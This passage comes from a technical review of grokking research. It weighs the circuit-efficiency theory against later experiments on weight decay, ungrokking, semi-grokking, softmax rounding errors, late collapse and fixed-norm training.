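Here η is the learning rate, λ is the weight decay, and V_mem and V_post are the squared parameter norms at memorization and after grokking. In the main runs, on addition modulo 97 with half of the pairs in training, the squared norm fell from about 3,900 to about 300. With η = 0.001 and λ = 1, weight decay shrinks the squared norm by about 0.2 percent per update, so it alone would take about 1,280 updates to produce this drop. The measured delay averaged 1,000 updates.

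Truong and colleagues tested the law in 293 runs. All 40 runs with a weight decay between 0.1 and 1 grokked, after an average of 12,700 updates at 0.1 and 2,100 at 1. With a weight decay of 2, only three of ten runs generalized, and with 5 none did, because the strong shrinkage kept the norm from growing large. The law also accounts for a task without grokking, in which the answer depends on whether an odd number of three particular input bits are 1. In all 15 runs on this task, the norm was larger at the end than at memorization, and generalization was not delayed.

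The law fits the effect of the learning rate less well. Cutting the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.0001 should lengthen training about tenfold if the norms stay the same, but the average time to generalization rose 57-fold. Because a logarithm changes slowly, the law also does not readily explain the steep increase in delay that Power and colleagues found as they shrank the training set.

The law takes the gap between the two norms as given, so it complements the efficiency theory, which is meant to explain the gap. But the efficiency theory concerns norms at equal logits, whereas Truong and colleagues record the norm when training accuracy first exceeds 99 percent. When they raised the modulus from 53 to 127, the number of training pairs rose from about 1,400 to 8,060, yet the squared norm at memorization fell from 5,366 to 3,207. This does not contradict the claim that memorizing more examples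 is less efficient, because the logits were not held equal.

### From lazy to rich learning

Another account, which does not rely on weight decay, treats grokking as a shift from lazy learning to feature learning, also known as rich learning. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, credit Tanishq Kumar and colleagues (2023) and Lyu and colleagues (2024) with studying it this way. In lazy learning, the weights move so little that the network's features stay almost as they were at the random start, and the network fits the data by recombining them, whereas in rich learning the features change. On this account, the network first fits the training set with features that suit the task poorly, and it generalizes once it has learned better ones.

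This could explain why the generalizing circuit comes late, which the efficiency theory does not. It conflicts more directly with the derivation of the delay law, in which Truong and colleagues treat the network as nearly linear in its weights between memorization and generalization. That is the lazy regime, which the network has to leave to form new features. They estimate that the approximation is guaranteed only for networks far wider than 2,000 units, and theirs have a width of 128. They defend it by noting that the norm declined almost exactly exponentially in their runs.

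The lazy-to-rich account also differs from the norm-based theories on what drives the switch. It can apply to networks that grok without weight decay, which the efficiency theory in its basic form does not cover. But the efficiency theory predicts that a network that has already learned good features will lose them if it continues training on fewer examples, and the lazy-to-rich account gives no obvious reason why this should happen.

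## Evidence from training experiments: ungrokking, semi-grokking and tests of weight decay

Varma and colleagues tested the efficiency theory by training networks on datasets of different sizes, in some cases for tens of millions of epochs. They found that the amount of data strongly affects which circuit prevails, as the theory predicts. But later experiments produced grokking without weight decay or a falling parameter norm.

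### Efficiency at different dataset sizes

Varma and colleagues needed networks that contained only one of the two circuits to measure each separately. For the memorizing networks, they gave the training pairs random labels, which left no rule to learn, and attributed the whole parameter norm to memorization. For the generalizing networks, they trained on large datasets and checked that more than 95 percent of the size of the logits came from the cosine waves of the addition rule. They varied the dataset size, the weight decay and the random starting point, then compared runs that ended with similar logits.

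The norm at a given logit rose with the number of examples in the memorizing networks but stayed the same in the generalizing networks. This result is the most direct support for the theory's main premise because it compares norms at equal logits.

The results varied considerably with the random starting point, and the most efficient memorizing networks needed less norm than some generalizing ones. Random labels also make memorization harder than usual, because a network can rarely store 50 + 80 and 80 + 50 as one fact. The effect should be modest, because with 30 percent of the table in training, merging such pairs would shorten the list of facts by about 15 percent.

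Varma and colleagues also tracked both circuits in one randomly chosen grokking run. They counted the cosine part of the logits as generalizing and the rest as memorizing, which tends to overstate the generalizing part. Training accuracy was perfect by epoch 200, when the weight norm peaked. The generalizing part had overtaken the memorizing part by epoch 1,500, but test loss began to fall only around epoch 3,500. Between epochs 200 and 1,500, both parts grew while the norm fell, so each circuit's efficiency can change during training, possibly because the network sheds weights that neither circuit needs.

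### Ungrokking

To test for ungrokking, Varma and colleagues trained networks on the full addition table and then continued training on only part of it. The rest of the table became the test set, so the networks had already trained on those pairs. Even so, when the part kept for training was small enough, test accuracy fell to nearly zero while training accuracy stayed at 100 percent. The change from high to low final test accuracy was sharp and occurred at almost the same dataset size for every strength of weight decay they compared.

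They repeated the experiment on other modular arithmetic tasks and on permutations, training for 100,000 further updates on the smaller dataset. Test accuracy fell in many cases, often to nearly zero. For most of these tasks, the transition point was again independent of the strength of weight decay.

Ungrokking is hard to explain if grokking is only a slow search for the rule, because these networks had already learned the rule and then lost it. It shows that further training can favor memorization when there is little data. It is weaker evidence that the parameter norm is the reason, since another pressure that depends on the amount of data could produce the same transition. A comparison with networks trained without weight decay would help distinguish these explanations.

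### Semi-grokking

Semi-grokking was harder to demonstrate, because networks trained from scratch take a very long time to generalize near the critical dataset size. Varma and colleagues trained ten networks at each of 20 dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050 examples. They chose sizes somewhat above their estimate of the critical size and relied on random variation to make the two circuits evenly matched in a few runs. At least 6 of the 200 runs clearly ended at a middling test accuracy. One of the runs they show reached 83 percent.

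Many other runs stalled for millions of epochs and then generalized fully. In one run on 1,532 examples, which Varma and colleagues describe as cherry-picked, test accuracy rose to about 55 percent after 8 million epochs and stayed there for another 10 million. The parameter norm then dropped suddenly and accuracy rose to 100 percent. They suspect the network had found a more efficient version of the generalizing circuit, and guess that many of the semi-grokking runs would also have generalized fully with more training.

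The experiment therefore shows that generalization can stall partway, but not that the two circuits settle into a permanent balance. The ungrokking runs are better evidence for a balance, because networks that started with the generalizing circuit also fell to middling accuracy at intermediate dataset sizes, and their final accuracy changed smoothly with the number of examples.

### Two different critical sizes

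The two experiments give different estimates of the critical dataset size. Networks that started with the generalizing circuit reached a final test accuracy of about 70 percent when trained on 800 to 1,000 examples. A network trained from scratch needed about 2,000 examples to reach a similar accuracy. Varma and colleagues conclude that the critical dataset size is an "oversimplified concept", because the starting weights and the course of training affect which circuits the network learns.

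In a related comparison, networks that started with the generalizing circuit always ended with a lower training loss than networks trained from scratch. A better solution therefore existed, but the networks trained from scratch had not found it. Efficiency may determine which solution is best but not which one a particular run finds.

### Weight decay and its substitutes

Nanda and colleagues found that their networks did not grok without some form of regularization, a restriction or penalty that discourages overfitting. In a typical run without weight decay, excluded loss did not rise, which suggests that the generalizing circuit never formed.

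Like weight decay, dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons at each update, led to grokking. It did so in all three runs with 20 percent of the neurons switched off and in all three with 50 percent. A penalty on the sum of the absolute values of the weights did not lead to grokking at any of the three strengths tested, so a general pressure toward small weights is not enough.

Nanda and colleagues speculate that weight decay and dropout both spread a computation over many neurons, which suits the cosine rule, while the absolute-value penalty concentrates it in a few. If so, the result is compatible with circuit efficiency, but efficiency depends on how one measures weight size. Many small weights can have a low sum of squares but a large sum of absolute values.

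Nanda and colleagues' networks with modulus 53 generalized with a weight decay of 5 but not with a weight decay of 1. They may have needed more time at the lower setting. Their standard run lasted 40,000 epochs, whereas Varma and colleagues' network with 1,532 examples needed about 450 times as many to generalize fully.

A more decisive test would be to train a network with a weight decay of 5 until it generalizes, then continue training it with a weight decay of 1. If the network kept its test accuracy, that would mean the lower weight decay had only slowed learning. If it went back to memorizing, that would mean the strength of weight decay affects which circuit the network ends up using.

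The amount of data needed to generalize also depends on the task. At modulus 401, Nanda and colleagues found that networks trained on 10 percent of the pairs, about 16,000 examples, memorized them and never generalized, while networks trained on 20 percent generalized immediately. No setting they tried at this modulus produced the delay that defines grokking.

### Rounding errors in the softmax

Prieto and colleagues give a different reason why networks often fail to grok without weight decay. Computers store numbers with limited precision. In the common 32-bit format, adding a number smaller than about 0.00000012 to 1 leaves exactly 1. Once the correct logit exceeds a wrong one by about 16, the wrong answer's term in the softmax is too small to change the result when added to the correct answer's term. If this happens for all the wrong answers, the computed loss on the example is exactly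 zero and the correct logit no longer receives a gradient, so the network can learn almost nothing more from that example.

Without weight decay, the network keeps scaling up its logits after it has memorized the training set, so it eventually reaches this point. Prieto and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers on addition modulo 113. With larger training sets, the networks began to generalize but stopped when the rounding errors set in. They got furthest with 64-bit arithmetic and least far with 16-bit. Networks trained on 40 percent of the pairs stopped before making any progress on the test set.

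Prieto and colleagues then replaced the exponential in the softmax with StableMax, a function that changes more slowly. It equals x + 1 for a logit x of zero or more, and 1/(1 − x) for a negative one. With StableMax, networks trained on 40 percent of the pairs grokked without weight decay, and their parameter norm rose substantially as they did.

This rules out weight decay and a falling norm as general requirements for grokking. It doesn't rule out a preference for efficient circuits, because a network can become more efficient while its logits and its norm both increase. Prieto and colleagues cite a proof by Kaifeng Lyu and Jian Li that, in a certain class of networks, training after perfect accuracy increases the correct answer's lead over the other answers, relative to the size of the weights. That amounts to a preference for efficiency without weight decay. But StableMax changes the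 loss, so the proof does not directly cover these runs. Comparing the logits of memorizing and generalizing networks at equal norm would be a better test.

In a second experiment, Prieto and colleagues removed the part of each update that points along the current weights, which mainly scales up the logits. Their networks then generalized without first overfitting, and one version reached 100 percent test accuracy within 400 updates. For small steps, this change keeps the weight norm almost constant, so the network can lower its loss mainly by using its existing norm more efficiently. The result fits the efficiency theory but suggests that the generalizing circuit is slow to learn partly because of the training method.

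Prieto and colleagues argue that weight decay helps mainly by preventing rounding errors and counteracting the growth of the logits. This explains why networks can fail to generalize without weight decay, but not readily why ungrokking occurs, in which networks with weight decay lose a rule they have already learned when they are trained further on a smaller dataset.

### Rising norms and grokked teachers

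In *When Data Falls Short*, Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025) make a stronger claim against the efficiency theory. They first trained a network on addition or subtraction modulo 113 until it grokked. They then used it as the teacher for a second network, the student, which learned the same operation modulo 107. The student trained on both the correct answers and the probabilities that the teacher gave to the possible answers, a method called knowledge distillation. All these networks used StableMax.

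Students trained with a teacher grokked on 25 and 20 percent of the pairs, with or without weight decay. Singh and colleagues put the threshold for grokking without a teacher at about 25 percent. In the students trained without weight decay, the parameter norm rose throughout training. Singh and colleagues conclude that this contradicts the explanations based on a falling norm, including circuit efficiency.

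The comparison does not support such a broad conclusion. A teacher gives the student more information about each example than the correct answer alone does. This may guide the student toward the rule, or make memorization harder because the student also has to reproduce the teacher's probabilities. The evidence of rising norms comes only from students with a teacher. No network trained on 30 percent of the pairs without a teacher or weight decay grokked within 15,000 updates. Singh and colleagues also compare the final norm with the norm at the start of training, whereas the efficiency theory is about the norms of memorizing and generalizing circuits that produce equal logits.

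Their threshold also depends on how long they trained. Without a teacher, networks trained on 20 percent of the pairs failed to generalize within 30,000 updates. Varma and colleagues' network trained on only 12 percent of the pairs (1,532 examples), yet it generalized after some 18 million epochs. The teacher clearly made generalization much faster, but the experiment does not show that the networks would never have generalized without it.

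### A second pressure, and late collapse

Varma and colleagues say the biggest limitation of their explanation is its dependence on weight decay, since earlier researchers had observed grokking without it. They suggest that at least one other pressure also favors the generalizing circuit, such as an inherent tendency of gradient-based training toward certain solutions. If the two pressures add up, grokking should slow down as weight decay weakens but could still occur without it. This fits the general pattern, and the proof by Lyu and Li offers one candidate for the second pressure. However, the extended theory is harder to refute without a way to measure that pressure.

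Such a pressure does not always keep a network at its best test accuracy. In *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, Prakash and Martin (2026) trained a network without weight decay on 1,000 images of handwritten digits. Test accuracy peaked after about a million updates and then fell to about 50 percent by 10 million, although the training set had not changed and training accuracy remained perfect. They call this collapse "anti-grokking". With a small weight decay of 0.01, test accuracy declined only slightly and then held steady.

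Prakash and Martin also trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, where average test accuracy fell from 97 percent in the grokking phase to 68 percent in the late phase. They describe both declines as a return to chance, but guessing would give 10 percent accuracy on the digits and 0.9 percent on addition.

Late collapse differs from ungrokking, which depends on a smaller dataset. The basic efficiency theory does not cover the digit network, which was trained without weight decay. The transformer could be a more serious problem for the theory, but Prakash and Martin do not report its weight decay.

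Their measurements also suggest that the transformer kept at least part of the generalizing circuit after its accuracy collapsed. The strongest wave of the addition rule in the average logits was about seven times as large in a network that had collapsed to 60 percent accuracy as in one at peak accuracy. Other parts of the logits must have grown enough to outweigh it on many unseen pairs. Prakash and Martin link the collapse to a few abnormally large weights, which weight decay would tend to limit.

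### Holding the norm fixed

Most of these experiments change the weight norm indirectly, through weight decay or the loss. Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, controlled it directly. They trained a small network without attention on 40 percent of the pairs in addition modulo 59. When they let the norm change freely, the network grokked at a value of about 54.6. In other runs, they waited until the network had memorized the training set, then rescaled all the weights after every update to hold the norm at a chosen value. The table gives the median number of updates before test accuracy reached 90 percent, over 16 runs per setting.

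| Held norm | Compared with free training | Learning rate 0.001 | Learning rate 0.008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46.4 | 15% lower | 1,492 | 587 |
| 54.6 | Equal | 4,077 | 1,256 |
| 62.8 | 15% higher | 13,426 | 8,007 |
| 71.0 | 30% higher | 27,925 | 16,893 |

A few runs at the highest norm and lower learning rate had not grokked after 30,000 updates, so that median is slightly too low. In a series with more closely spaced norms, the delay roughly doubled each time the held norm was raised by 10 percent of the free-training value, up to 25 percent above that value, and grew more slowly beyond that. Rescaling the weights only once had little effect, because the norm soon returned to its usual course.

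These runs are good evidence that the norm affects when a network groks. They also show that the norm does not have to fall during the transition or reach one particular value. This limits the scope of the same research group's delay law, in which the norm falls to a threshold, and Truong and colleagues treat that law as a description of training in which the norm can change freely. They suggest that an earlier experiment, in which freezing the norm seemed to prevent grokking, may have ended too soon.

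The efficiency theory fits this result better, because the circuits still compete when the norm is fixed. When some weights grow, the rescaling shrinks all the others, so the network can still lower its loss by shifting norm to the circuit that produces larger logits for the same norm. But Truong and colleagues did not measure or alter the two circuits separately. Their experiment supports the claim that the norm affects when grokking happens, but not that it explains why the network ends up using the general rule instead of memorization.

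The effect also depends on the network and the task. It was about twice as steep in a one-layer attention model, where holding the norm 15 percent above its free-training value lengthened the median time from 6,608 to 73,966 updates. It largely disappeared when the model included layer normalization, which rescales the network's internal signals and so weakens the link between the sizes of the weights and the logits. When the task was to determine whether a few selected bits contain an odd number of ones, holding the norm high had no effect beyond that of weaker weight decay.

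Evidence on model size is more limited. Truong and colleagues summarize a 2026 study by Manir and Rupa, who varied the depth and type of network on modular addition. Weight decay mattered more than architecture, and with matched settings the delay before grokking differed by about 11 percent between transformers and simpler networks. In five networks with layers of 512 units, the average size of a weight at grokking was similar, though the delays varied widely. Manir and Rupa trained only one network per configuration in that comparison and did not control the weight norm, so the result is correlational.
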